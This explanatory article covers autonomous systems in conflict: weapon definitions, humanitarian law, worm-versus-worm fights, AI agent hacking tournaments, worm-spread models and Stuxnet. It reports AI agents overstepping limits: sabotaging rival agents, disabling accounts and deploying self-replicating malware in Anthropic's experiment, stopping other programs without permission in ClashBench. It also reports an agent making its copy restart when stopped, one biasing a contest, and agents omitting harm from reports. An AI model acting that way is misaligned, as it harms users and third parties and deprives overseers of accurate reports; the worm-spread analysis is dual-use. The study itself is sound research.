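# Autonomous AI systems in adversarial confrontation and limits on their targeting and spread

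## What are autonomous systems in confrontation, and whom must they spare?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that, after a person activates it, chooses and carries out actions without further human decisions. Such systems are in confrontation when they have opposed goals and act on and react to each other. They can be programs on a computer network, weapons on land, at sea or in the air, or spacecraft in orbit. Much of the debate about these systems concerns whether a machine that one side sends against another will harm people who have no part in the fight.

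In the simplest case on a network, two programs fight each other on one computer. Kott and Stump (2019), in *Intelligent Autonomous Things on the Battlefield*, a chapter from the US Army Research Laboratory, imagine a military vehicle with enemy malware on one of its computers. The enemy is jamming the radio, so specialists at a distant headquarters cannot help, and any soldiers nearby have neither the skill nor the time. A defensive program on the same computer must therefore find the malware and delete or quarantine it without human help. The malware searches for the defender to destroy it, and each program tries to stay hidden from the other. Kott and Stump wrote that such defenders did not yet exist and were a topic of research.

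In a second case, from the war in Ukraine, a Ukrainian interceptor drone called the Zirka destroyed a Geran-5, a jet-powered Russian attack drone, at an altitude of about 3,500 metres and a speed of about 400 km/h. El Español's *Zirka, el dron ucraniano con inteligencia artificial que caza y destruye* (2026) bases its account on an announcement by the developers, who did not disclose the place or the conditions. The Zirka carries a small computer with an image-recognition model that can pick out enemy drones up to a kilometre away. The operator confirms the identification, the drone then tracks the target by itself, and the pilot adjusts the closing speed. A person therefore still approves the target, which may not be true of the jammed vehicle.

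### What makes a system autonomous

Autonomous systems are usually defined by what they do after activation. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war, has written several such definitions. ICRC (2019) described autonomous systems in general, including civilian robots, as systems that work without human intervention by interacting with their surroundings.

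The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) defines an autonomous weapon more narrowly, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Its sensors measure heat, movement, shape or radio signals, and it strikes when the readings match a general "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. Saying that the weapon "chooses" a target is shorthand for this matching. Nobody, including the user, can therefore determine beforehand who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, a point repeated in ICRC (2026). The ICRC insists that a human always decides whether to launch the attack and is responsible for it.

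The US Department of Defense applies nearly the same test in its directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The current version's definition includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, provided that they can select and engage targets without further input (DefenseScoop, 2023).

Remote control is easy to distinguish from autonomy, because a person makes each choice and the machine carries it out. Automation is harder to distinguish, because a machine can do almost everything itself and still leave the choice of target to a person. *Next-generation interceptors* by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence describes a drone system that, by the ministry's own count, automates 95% of an interception, from launch to the destruction of the attacking drone. Yet the operator selects the target and gives the command to engage. Artificial intelligence is therefore not sufficient for autonomy, nor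 is it necessary. A landmine has no computer and hardly any moving parts, but the ICRC classes it as an unsophisticated autonomous weapon because whoever steps on it sets it off.

A weapon's classification depends on how people use it as well as what it can do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists the US military's three levels: autonomous weapons, operator-supervised ones, and semi-autonomous ones, which may engage only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The Altius, an American drone, can reportedly run a whole mission by itself, but its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each engagement, which makes it semi-autonomous in use. The Zirka, whose operator confirms each target, seems to be semi-autonomous in use too.

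Other cases remain in dispute. Some analysts concluded from a 2021 United Nations report that the Turkish Kargu-2 had attacked retreating forces in Libya with no link to an operator, but its manufacturer rejects that description. Russia deployed the V2U munition in February 2025. Ukrainian intelligence has called it autonomous, and it reportedly selects and engages targets without operator control. Just Security concludes that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning, so when a news report uses the phrase, it helps to check who or what selected the target.

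### Three arenas and two claims

These definitions developed around physical weapons and do not fit software well. A program that finds and disables other programs without supervision meets the functional test. But the 2012 version of the US directive exempted cyber weapons from the senior review it required for autonomous weapons, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

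Jayshree Pandya, who runs the consultancy Risk Group, considered software and physical weapons together in Cognitive World's *The Weaponization Of Artificial Intelligence*. She described a battlefield without borders in "cyberspace, geospace, and space". Cyberspace means computers and the networks between them, and space means orbit. Pandya did not define geospace, which in physics means the region of space near Earth. Because she lists it separately from space, it is best read here as the physical battlefield on land, at sea and in the air.

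Pandya made two claims that deserve a test, but argued for neither. The first is that automated warfare has already begun in cyberspace, where "anyone and everyone is a target", and she cited no incident to support it. The second is that AI will go to war with other AI, which she expected to add enormous risks to software's existing security problems. She stated this in a subordinate clause, as something that will simply happen.

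The first claim also confuses what a system targets with what it can reach. A system's target set is the people, objects or machines that its users intend it to act against. A program with a very small target set might still reach anybody's computer, which would leave everyone exposed. How widely attackers choose their targets and how often programs with narrow target sets hurt bystanders are empirical questions.

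The arenas differ in how far a system can stray. Fuel and range limit a drone. The first version of the Zirka could fly for about 20 minutes and reach 30 kilometres, according to El Español. Software has no such limit if it can copy itself from one machine to others, which is called propagation, or spread. The networks of a modern battlefield also give it many machines to spread to. Kott and Stump thought it reasonable to expect a million or more connected devices per square kilometre in a large city, many of them owned by civilians.

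### Two ways for confinement to fail

Confinement means keeping a system's targets and spread within the limits its users set. It fails when the system acts against something outside its target set or reaches a place nobody intended. These failures have different causes and need different remedies, though people often call both "loss of control".

A mine can harm the wrong person without spreading, since it stays where soldiers laid it and makes no copies of itself. When a farmer steps on it, the fault lies in the target check, the test a system uses to establish whether what it has found belongs to its target set. The mine tests only for weight or contact, so a farmer sets it off just as a soldier would.

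The defensive program on the military vehicle can illustrate the opposite. Kott and Stump gave it two separate rules. It may take destructive action only on the computer where it resides, and it may copy itself only under exceptional, well-specified conditions and only between friendly computers. Suppose a copy breaks the second rule and lands on a hospital's computer. If it finds no enemy malware there, it deletes nothing, so it has spread where it should not have without attacking anyone.

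The same example shows how one failure can lead to the other. The first rule limits destructive action to wherever the program resides, which is the hospital once the stray copy arrives there. If the copy then finds something it takes for enemy malware, the rule permits it to act. Kott and Stump conceded that their defender could break the very computer it protects, or corrupt important data. They accepted this risk because in war the alternative may be deaths, but the hospital never agreed to it. Kott and Stump also set aside the old objections to "good viruses" because their program would spread only among authorised machines. This assumes that confinement holds.

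Even a well-built target check needs a clearly defined set of targets. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, 20 minutes after reconnaissance aircraft detected it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. Even if every drone works perfectly, it is unclear under the US definitions whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation.

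### Whom the law protects

The law of war, or international humanitarian law, governs autonomous weapons and cyber operations in armed conflict as it does any other means of fighting. Its basic terms are these:

- **Non-combatants** are civilians and others whom the law protects from attack, such as medical staff. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Homes, hospitals and other civilian objects have protection too, and so do soldiers who are wounded, sick or surrendering.
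- **Distinction** is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives.
- **Proportionality** forbids an attack when the harm it would foreseeably do to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage that the attacker expects.
- **Precautions** are the feasible steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to verify the target and to spare civilians.
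- **An indiscriminate attack** is one that the attacker does not, or cannot, direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the law requires. The treaty text is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

The two halves of the last definition correspond roughly to the two failures of confinement. A weapon that cannot distinguish its target from its surroundings falls under the first half, and a program whose spread nobody can stop may fall under the second.

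People and objects can gain or lose protection between a system's activation and its strike, which is especially difficult for a machine that works from a fixed target profile. The ICRC therefore separates objects that are military by nature, such as warships and incoming missiles, from objects that become military objectives only through circumstances. An attack drone in flight is among the clearest targets. Computers are much harder to classify, because their status depends on facts that a scan of the machine cannot establish. In its questions and answers on military AI, the ICRC explains that a technology company's infrastructure is civilian unless its use contributes effectively to military action and its destruction or capture would bring a definite military advantage.

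People are even harder for autonomous weapons to classify correctly. A soldier laying down a weapon to surrender may produce sensor readings similar to those of a soldier about to shoulder one. The ICRC finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

### Why an opponent makes behaviour harder to predict

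Any machine can fail by accident. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the US directive lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons. Engineers can often estimate how frequently such failures happen. Those estimates are much less useful for the machines Kott and Stump describe, which have to survive in an "intentionally hostile and not merely randomly dangerous world".

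For example, suppose a target check errs on one input in ten thousand. If inputs arrive by chance, users can expect about one error in ten thousand encounters and plan for it. An opponent who discovers the bad input and can produce it at will may cause the error every time. The test result was correct, but only for conditions without an opponent. This is a real possibility in image recognition, which the Zirka depends on. Kott and Stump cite experiments in which small changes to an image fooled a trained model, even when the attacker had no inside knowledge of the system.

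Jamming cuts the link through which a person could correct the machine. Kott and Stump provided for a human controller who can observe and redirect the defensive program, but acknowledged that such control would often be impossible.

Opponents also adapt. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said that each side usually finds an answer to the other's new technology within weeks or months (Censor.NET, *Ukraine is already successfully intercepting 'Shahed' drones*, 2026). Russia, for example, has moved to jet-powered attack drones, which can fly at up to 600 km/h and whose use rose about fivefold between June and July 2026, according to a Ukrainian air force spokesperson (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine has 'successfully tested' new interceptor against Russian jet-powered drones, Zelensky says*). For the mobile teams that try to shoot drones down, the time to react can shrink from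 about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, 2026). At that pace, it becomes hard to have an operator confirm each target.

One response is to let the machine learn during the fight, but military engineers and humanitarian lawyers view this differently. Kott and Stump want their defensive program to learn by itself because enemy malware changes quickly. The ICRC holds that a weapon whose functioning can change after an attack begins is likely to be indiscriminate by nature, since its commander cannot foresee what it will do. The two positions do not quite conflict, because Kott and Stump's program is meant to defend its own side's computers, but they would if it spread to civilian machines.

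The ICRC concludes that hacking, deception and unforeseen interactions with enemy systems make autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in war than in peacetime. It infers this from how the weapons work and gives no failure rates. Navies and armies have used automatic defences against incoming enemy missiles for years, which is some evidence against this conclusion. But the ICRC reports that these weapons mostly operate where no civilians are present, many are fixed in place, and almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene. It sees military interest moving away from those conditions, towards swarms, more kinds of targets and more varied settings.

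## How do autonomous programs behave when they fight each other on a network?

The ICRC based its warning that opposing systems may interact in ways nobody foresaw on reasoning about how weapons work, but computer networks offer actual cases. Programs have attacked one another on other people's computers for more than twenty years, and these fights show what happens to the computers' owners, who never chose a side. Since 2016, researchers have also staged such fights in tournaments and laboratories, where they are easier to measure.

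### Worms that attacked other worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without a person's help. The worm Blaster began to spread on 11 August 2003 through a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had issued a patch less than four weeks earlier, but many owners had not installed it. Infected computers often restarted repeatedly, and Blaster's author had also programmed the worm to make them flood one of Microsoft's update sites with traffic.

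A week later an unknown author released a second worm, called Welchia or Nachi, which could enter through the same flaw. Welchia stopped Blaster, deleted its file, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. A technician would have done roughly the same on a single machine, and the patch, once installed, kept Blaster from coming back. Welchia was also programmed to delete itself after a set date.

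To find more machines to infect, each copy of Welchia sent test messages to one address after another to see which computers would answer. So many copies did this at once that the messages clogged whole networks. Welchia disrupted Air Canada's check-in systems and the intranet that the US Navy and Marine Corps share, and it infected cash machines at two banks. It also restarted computers without their owners' permission and installed a patch that nobody had tested on those systems. Welchia could fetch the patch for only a few language versions of Windows, so computers running other versions got a second worm and no patch.

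Welchia's target check seems to have worked, since it deleted Blaster and left the computer owners' files alone. Its spread had no comparable limit, and it could use computers that had never had Blaster as easily as those that had. Welchia illustrates the problem behind the old objections to "good viruses", which Kott and Stump set aside for their own defender. Nobody has a reliable figure for Welchia's total cost, partly because another worm, Sobig, was spreading in the same week.

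In 2004 rival worm writers fought each other through their programs. MyDoom and Bagle appeared in January, spread by email and gave their makers remote control of the computers they infected. Netsky followed in February and deleted the settings that made its rivals run after a restart. The writers hid insults to each other in the code and quickly released new versions. Some later versions of Bagle removed Netsky in return. In May German police arrested Netsky's author, a teenager called Sven Jaschan.

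Netsky removed Bagle from computers but repaired nothing, so the owner was left with one infection in place of another. It also sent copies of itself to the email addresses it found on the computer, so the fight reached strangers' inboxes. One version made computers beep for hours on a set morning, and others made them flood file-sharing websites with traffic.

By 2016, malware programs were competing for control of cameras, video recorders and home routers. Mirai took over such devices and used them to flood websites with traffic. In October 2016, one flood made many large American sites unreachable for hours. Mirai also shut down rival malware on the devices it infected and closed the routes other programs could use to get in. Hajime, a worm that researchers discovered that same month, competed for the same devices. It closed several of the routes that Mirai used and had no attack function.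 In a message left on the devices, its author claimed to be a "white hat", a hacker with good intentions.

The security company Kaspersky counted nearly 300,000 devices infected with the Hajime worm in the spring of 2017. Hajime lived only in a device's working memory, so a restart erased both the worm and its protection. The device was then still vulnerable, and the first worm to reach it could take it over. While Hajime was running, a stranger could send new code to the device at any time. Owners depended on this person's continued good intentions, and most did not know the person existed.

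### The Cyber Grand Challenge

These worms followed fixed instructions and could attack only the rivals that their programmers already knew. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, wanted machines that could find and repair unknown flaws. It held the final of its Cyber Grand Challenge in August 2016. *From mayhem to multi-agent hackers* (Shapira, 2026) describes seven racks of computers facing one another in a Las Vegas ballroom, without human operators.

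Each of the seven machines had to look after identical copies of programs that the organisers had written for the contest, with flaws hidden in them. The final lasted for about 95 rounds of some five minutes each. During a round, a machine could submit a repaired version of a program it was defending. It could also submit an attack on the same program in its rivals' hands. A referee system then ran the repairs and the attacks and worked out the score for each program:

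Score = 100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ran from 0 to 1 and measured whether the program still worked properly and as fast as before. Security was 2 if no rival had broken into the program during the round and 1 if any had. Evaluation started at 1 and rose to 2 as the machine broke into more of its six rivals' copies. A machine that did nothing and that nobody attacked therefore scored 100 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 200. Breaking into three of the six rivals would have raised the score to 300.

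Because the factors multiply, a program scored nothing while it was offline, however secure it was, and installing a repair took it offline for a round. If a rival breaks into a program every round, the program scores only 100 points per round. A perfect repair loses 100 points in the round when it is installed but gains an extra 100 in each later round, so it soon makes up the loss. If nobody is attacking the program, the same repair loses 200 points and gains nothing.

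The winner was Mayhem, which the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure had built to weigh the outage a repair would cause before installing it. Mayhem took a good lead, then malfunctioned and failed to submit working repairs and attacks for much of the later game. It still won, with about 270,000 points to the runner-up's 262,000. The scoring formula helps explain the win, because Mayhem's programs kept running and earning points while it was impaired, and each repair its rivals made caused them an outage. Mayhem played against human teams at the DEF CON hacking conference later that week and came last.

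The arena excluded most of the conditions that had made the worms harmful. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) describes it as a purpose-built network with no connection to any other. The machines could not copy themselves or attack each other's hardware, and they interacted only through the referee. No third party's software ran alongside the contested programs. DARPA penalized outages, but only contestants could suffer them.

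### AI agents with incompatible tasks

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model plans and takes a series of actions with software tools. On 13 August 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported an experiment in which several agents had full control of one machine and could not all succeed. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), behaviour the company had seen in real use inspired the experiment.

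In each episode, Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model on three virtual machines, which are simulated computers. A fourth ran server software written in Python. Each copy had to rewrite that software in a different programming language, so only one could have its version in place at the end. Anthropic did not tell the copies about each other. It watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model.

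Although nobody had asked them to fight, every model Anthropic tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. The agents disabled each other's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and stopped rival processes. They also disguised harmful code as another agent's work, and Anthropic describes some of what they deployed as "self-replicating malware". One of the models, Mythos Preview, noted in its reasoning that it could remove the others' access. It called this "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed it against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable.

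Anthropic sorted the endings into four groups. An episode ended by force when one agent locked the others out, by passivity when all but one gave up, and by truce when all three agreed on a way to stop. The remaining episodes never settled. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes (about 118 of 120), whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, but dozens with the two older models remained unresolved.

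The 98% describes how episodes ended, not how peacefully the models behaved throughout. In some episodes, a Mythos model locked its rivals out and only later restored their access. Anthropic observes that the more capable models were not consistently better at avoiding conflict and could take forceful action faster.

Still, the agents did change course when they made truces. They left apologies in shared files, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 episodes, they organised a speed contest between the three versions of the software and accepted the result. In one of these, the agent working on the Rust version looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own version. It won, and the other two agents abandoned their users' instructions, so a truce can leave users without the work they asked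 for.

The most useful result for the debate on autonomous warfare is that an incompatible task and enough access were sufficient for sabotage, without an order to attack or even an enemy. The models also made the same mistake of treating conflicting instructions as hostility. If agents on the same side can make this mistake, a defensive program might also mistake an accident or a neutral party's software for an attack.

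The rates themselves do not apply to opposing militaries. Anthropic built the conflict into the task and gave the agents control of the shared server, so the figures do not measure how often such fights occur in ordinary use. Military systems would know about their opponent from the start. They would also probably run on different models, and Anthropic found that copies of one model often make the same choices, which may have made agreement easier. Most importantly, the three agents had no real quarrel once they understood the mix-up, and they could turn to a human with authority over all of them. Two opposing armies have a real quarrel and no shared authority. An enemy's offer of a truce could also be a trick, and a military agent that accepted it might be failing at its job.

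Another of Anthropic's experiments resembles Welchia more closely. Agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other means of coordinating. They soon flooded it with automatic requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, 2.4 million requests produced 117 accepted jobs. None of the agents attacked another, but their combined traffic made the system nearly useless to all of them.

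### Attacking agents against defending agents

Developers usually test an AI agent's hacking skills on problems with no opponent. 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026), a Chinese news article on 466 matches between agents, raises this as an objection to the solve rates of 80% or more that developers now report on common tests.

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) reports a smaller tournament of 23 matches, each 15 minutes long. Both teams received identical computers with security flaws, and each ran two agents, one to defend its own computer and one to break into the other team's. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025 that is far behind today's best. Teams earned points for capturing hidden files, known as flags, and for keeping their own services running.

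The 23 matches gave 46 team results. The counts below follow from the percentages that Balassone and colleagues report.

| Result | Teams (of 46) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the rival's computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent repaired at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Repaired a flaw and kept services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Repaired a flaw, kept services available and had no break-in | 7 | 15.2% |

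Defence looks better than attack in the first two rows, and the difference is statistically significant, but it disappears when a successful defence must also keep the service running. Of the 25 teams that repaired a flaw, 14 did not keep the service fully available. In some cases the defending agent had damaged a part of the system it had no reason to touch, such as the settings for remote login.

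The match results are consistent with this. Twelve matches were draws, and in most of these neither side captured anything. Captured flags decided only three of the 11 matches with a winner. The other eight went to the side whose services had suffered less.

Balassone and colleagues present their results as evidence against the claim that AI favours attackers, which slightly overstates what they found. Finding no difference in 46 results does not show that attack and defence are equally strong, and 15 minutes gives a patient attacker little time. Some of the researchers also work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested, and the paper urges defenders to adopt such software.

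*Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, by some of the same researchers, used a stronger model and bigger networks. On a simulated network of 30 computers with no defender, an attacking agent running Claude Opus 4.6 captured 20 of 30 flags. A defending agent on a single computer made almost no difference, because the attacker used the others. When one defending agent had full control of all 30 computers, the attacker captured nothing.

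The test counted captured flags and ignored outages, so it scored this result as a complete success for the defence. But the defending agents had blocked network traffic so broadly that every server was unreachable, and customers would have been shut out along with the attackers. A hospital or a bank would hardly consider this a defence, although a military unit might accept it for an hour.

The results were more mixed on two exercises from a commercial provider of military training networks. In one, an attacker took all 16 computers when unopposed but none against a defending agent. In the other, the defence cut the number of computers lost by 45%. A smaller model in that second exercise spotted the attacker ten times as fast, but it locked itself out and lost 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defence. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also gave defenders advantages that they might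 not have in war, including administrator passwords, plans of the network and, in these exercises, a 30-minute head start.

### The forecast of goodware against malware

Military researchers expected such fights well before AI agents could take part in them. Théron and Kott (2019), in *When Autonomous Intelligent Goodware will Fight Autonomous Intelligent Malware*, forecast that armies would need "goodware", their name for defensive programs like the one Kott and Stump imagined on a jammed vehicle. They reasoned that weapons would become autonomous, battlefield networks would grow too complex for people to monitor, and malware would learn to choose its own targets and plan its own attacks.

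Their goodware, which follows a design by a NATO research group, would fight malware that had already got inside rather than keep it out. In 2019, the group did not expect the technology to be ready for daily military use for another 10 to 15 years (2029 to 2034).

The forecast has held up fairly well so far. AI agents can now both attack and defend on test networks, but it is less clear whether anyone would trust the defending agents with a working system. In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) describe a defensive system in which fixed rules handle familiar threats and an AI model handles unfamiliar ones. They tried it on two test networks against seven kinds of attack. They warn that an unconstrained AI model can put a company's operations at risk, and their measure of success accounts for the disruption that the defence itself causes, which the 30-computer test left out.

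*AI to AI Autonomous Cyber Warfare*, a 2026 conference paper by Wilson and Donnelly, calls fully autonomous cyber war between AI systems a major global risk but not a current capability. The paper treats this as generally accepted and offers little argument for it. The claim about current capability does fit the matches above, since people set up all of them, supplied the targets and confined the fighting to test networks.

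The forecast is less convincing where it divides programs neatly into goodware and malware. Welchia and Hajime each removed or kept out a harmful program, but did so on machines whose owners had never agreed to it. In Anthropic's experiment, all three agents had legitimate tasks, and each became malware from the point of view of the other two. Whether a program counts as goodware seems to depend less on its purpose than on what the machine's owner has permitted.

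Théron and Kott point out that goodware must be compatible with the security software already on its own side's computers, which might otherwise stop or destroy it.

### Behaviours that recur

In these cases, the programs that prevailed usually did so by controlling access. Welchia installed a patch that shut out Blaster. Mirai and Hajime closed the routes into a device, and Anthropic's agents removed each other's accounts. Acting early matters because when two programs both have full control of a computer, either can delete the other, and the one that waits may never get to respond. Greater speed or capability only improves a program's chance of acting first.

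The programs then tried to keep control of the machine. Hajime kept its devices without using them for anything, as far as researchers could tell. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) reports that an AI agent twice set its copy to restart automatically if someone stopped it, though nobody had asked it to.

A program that takes over computing resources can harm the machine's owner, and *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily AI agents do this. It put 17 models through 268 situations in which an agent could not complete its task because another program was already using something it needed, such as memory, disk space or a network port. The other program was doing useful work and did not fight back. The agent was able to stop it but did not have permission to do so. The agent was supposed to look for a way around the conflict and, if it found none, explain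 the problem and let the user decide.

In 44.5% of runs, the agent finished its own task and the other program failed. A second AI model reviewed the agents' actions and judged that they had interfered deliberately in 57.1% of runs, including failed attempts. In one case, GPT-5.5 shut down a live service to free a graphics processor for a training job. In another, Qwen3.8-Max cancelled a team's regular meeting to free a room for a client.

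These rates apply to situations that Xie and colleagues designed to produce a conflict, which are far less common in everyday work. But the agents faced no opponent or threat, so confrontation cannot explain what they did. An obstacle was apparently enough to trigger the behaviour. Telling the agents to leave existing tasks alone reduced it but did not end it, and giving them permission to stop other processes increased it.

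Penalties can restrain this to some degree. The Cyber Grand Challenge penalized its machines for every outage, and one of them, Mayhem, withheld repairs when the penalty would outweigh the benefit. The agents in the 2025 tournament also lost points for outages, yet more than half of the teams that repaired a flaw failed to keep their services fully available. Outside a tournament, often nobody is tracking the damage. In 31.9% of the runs in which an agent succeeded in a way that harmed another program, its final report mentioned neither the conflict nor how the agent responded to it.

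## Why does self-spreading software reach machines it was not meant for?

To spread, a worm needs a machine it can reach over some connection and a weakness on that machine that lets it in. A machine can meet both conditions whether or not it belongs to the intended victim. Welchia, a worm written to remove another worm, could therefore enter computers that had never had the other worm.

The software a computer runs and the networks it connects to both depend on ordinary commercial decisions. Rowe (2015), in *Distinctive Ethical Challenges of Cyberweapons*, points out that armed forces use much of the same software as civilians, such as Windows and common web browsers, so a flaw that lets a worm into a military computer will often let it into civilian ones too. Companies also connect networks for business reasons, linking a factory to its contractors or a head office to its branches abroad.

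In January 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear power plant in Ohio through a contractor's line that bypassed the plant's firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours. The reactor was already shut down, and nobody was hurt.

### How quickly a worm spreads

Code Red appeared in July 2001 and infected web servers that ran Microsoft software. Its main target was the White House website, which it was designed to flood with traffic from infected servers belonging to outsiders on set days of the month. The White House moved the site to another address, so the flood missed. By then Code Red had infected about 359,000 servers around the world, nearly all of them within 14 hours on 19 July.

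Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived a growth model from data on this outbreak. It is the logistic equation, which biologists also use for populations that grow until they run out of room:

da/dt = K a (1 − a)

- **a** is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has already infected, from 0 to 1.
- **t** is time, so da/dt is the speed at which that share grows.
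- **K** is the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time at the start, when almost all the others are still clean.
- **1 − a** is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has not yet infected.

In the model, any infected machine can contact any other and tries addresses at random. At first the infected share, a, is tiny and 1 − a is close to 1, so a grows exponentially and doubles every 0.69/K units of time. Growth is fastest when half of the vulnerable machines are infected. It then slows because more attempts reach machines that already have the worm.

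For a worm that tries random addresses, K is the number of addresses each copy tries per unit of time, multiplied by the chance that an address belongs to a vulnerable machine. Early in the Slammer outbreak, each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second, out of some 4.3 billion possible ones. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, K was about 0.07 per second, so each copy infected a new machine about every 14 seconds. At that rate, the number of infected machines should double about every 10 seconds, which is close to the 8.5 seconds that researchers measured.

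The table compares the two worms. The values of K follow from the measured doubling times, and the predictions assume that each outbreak began with one infected machine.

| | Code Red (July 2001) | Slammer (January 2003) |
|---|---|---|
| Machines infected | About 359,000 | At least 75,000 |
| Early doubling time | About 37 minutes | About 8.5 seconds |
| K | About 1.1 per hour | About 4.9 per minute |
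| Predicted time to infect 90% | About 13 hours | Under 3 minutes |
| Observed | Nearly all in under 14 hours | 90% in about 10 minutes |

The model fits Code Red well, but it fits Slammer only for the first few minutes. Slammer then slowed because its own traffic had filled the network links it needed. Although Slammer had no destructive function and Microsoft had issued a patch six months earlier, this traffic stopped thousands of Bank of America's cash machines from working, delayed Continental Airlines flights and forced an emergency call centre near Seattle to work on paper.

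The equation has no term for a machine's owner, its country or its part in a war. An attacker who wants those things to affect the spread has to write them into the program. Slammer's outbreak was also nearly complete within ten minutes, so its author could not have stopped it in time after noticing a mistake.

Code Red's copies were set to stop spreading on the 20th of each month, a time limit that should have ended the outbreak in July. But some infected servers had their clocks set wrongly and were still searching for machines to infect when August began, so other servers caught the worm again. A later worm, Code Red II, removed the original from many servers, but the original recovered after Code Red II expired in October.

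### Why a limit on each copy does not limit the total

An attacker might try to confine a worm by limiting how many machines each copy can infect. Suppose that the limit is three, that every copy uses its full allowance and that nothing limits the number of generations. The first machine infects three others, those three infect nine, and so on. After ten generations, the total is:

1 + 3 + 9 + ... + 3^10 = 88,573 machines

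Limiting how many copies each copy can make therefore does not limit the total. The example is simplified, since a real worm's copies often fail or land on machines that are already infected. Limiting the number of generations would be much more effective. If copying stopped after the second generation, the total would be 13.

Rowe gives a more general condition for limited spread. He multiplies the number of connections a typical machine has by the chance that the worm crosses each one, which gives the average number of new infections per infection. If the average is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last, and the expected total is 1 divided by (1 minus the average). An average of 0.5 gives two machines in total, and 0.9 gives ten. If the average is above 1, the worm can keep spreading until it runs out of vulnerable machines or people start to repair them.

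Confinement is hard to plan because the average depends on other people's networks as well as on the program. An attacker can write and test the code, but usually cannot know how many contractors a victim has or how many clients those contractors visit.

### Stuxnet

The makers of the Stuxnet worm tried to limit it. They designed it to damage centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. By most accounts the makers were the United States and Israel, although neither government has formally acknowledged this.

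The *Stuxnet Dossier*, an analysis of the code by the security company Symantec, describes a very narrow target check. Stuxnet checked for a particular model of Siemens industrial controller, a small computer that runs machinery. The controller had to be connected to at least 33 motor drives from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. Before acting, Stuxnet monitored the drives for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at the expected speeds. If any of these conditions failed, it did not interfere with the machinery.

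When everything matched, Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuge motors. According to *To kill a centrifuge*, a study by Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, it raised the rotors from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again. The attackers seem to have wanted to wear out the centrifuges while making the damage look like poor reliability.

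Nobody outside Iran knows exactly how much damage Stuxnet did. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* notes that 1,000 centrifuges would be over a tenth of the largest number ever installed there. Inspectors' reports show that Iran disconnected many centrifuges around that time. But Langner cautions that the problems at Natanz could have had another cause, since Iran had never managed to run this type of centrifuge reliably.

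The earliest known version of Stuxnet hardly spread. Someone had to install it directly or pass on an infected project file, which worked only on computers with the right Siemens software. The version that appeared in 2009 could copy itself across local networks and through USB sticks. Langner suggests that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who carried equipment into the plant. To reach the target, the attackers seem to have accepted looser limits on where the software could spread.

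The newer version of Stuxnet had two main limits. The worm deleted itself from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers, and it was programmed to stop infecting machines on 24 June 2012. The first limit was weaker than the cap in the example above because it applied to each stick, not each computer. One infected computer could infect several sticks, and the limit did not apply to copying across a network. The expiry date did little to limit how far the worm spread, because it came three years after the first known infection with this version and nearly two years after the worm became public.

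Rowe wrote in 2015 that Stuxnet was still circulating, but he gives no data. If it was, computers with wrong clocks may be one reason, as they were when Code Red revived.

By 29 September 2010, Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Their internet addresses were spread across more than 155 countries. The count leaves out computers that could not contact the attackers' servers, such as those without an internet connection. Iran also seems to have blocked connections to those servers in August, so the count probably misses later infections there.

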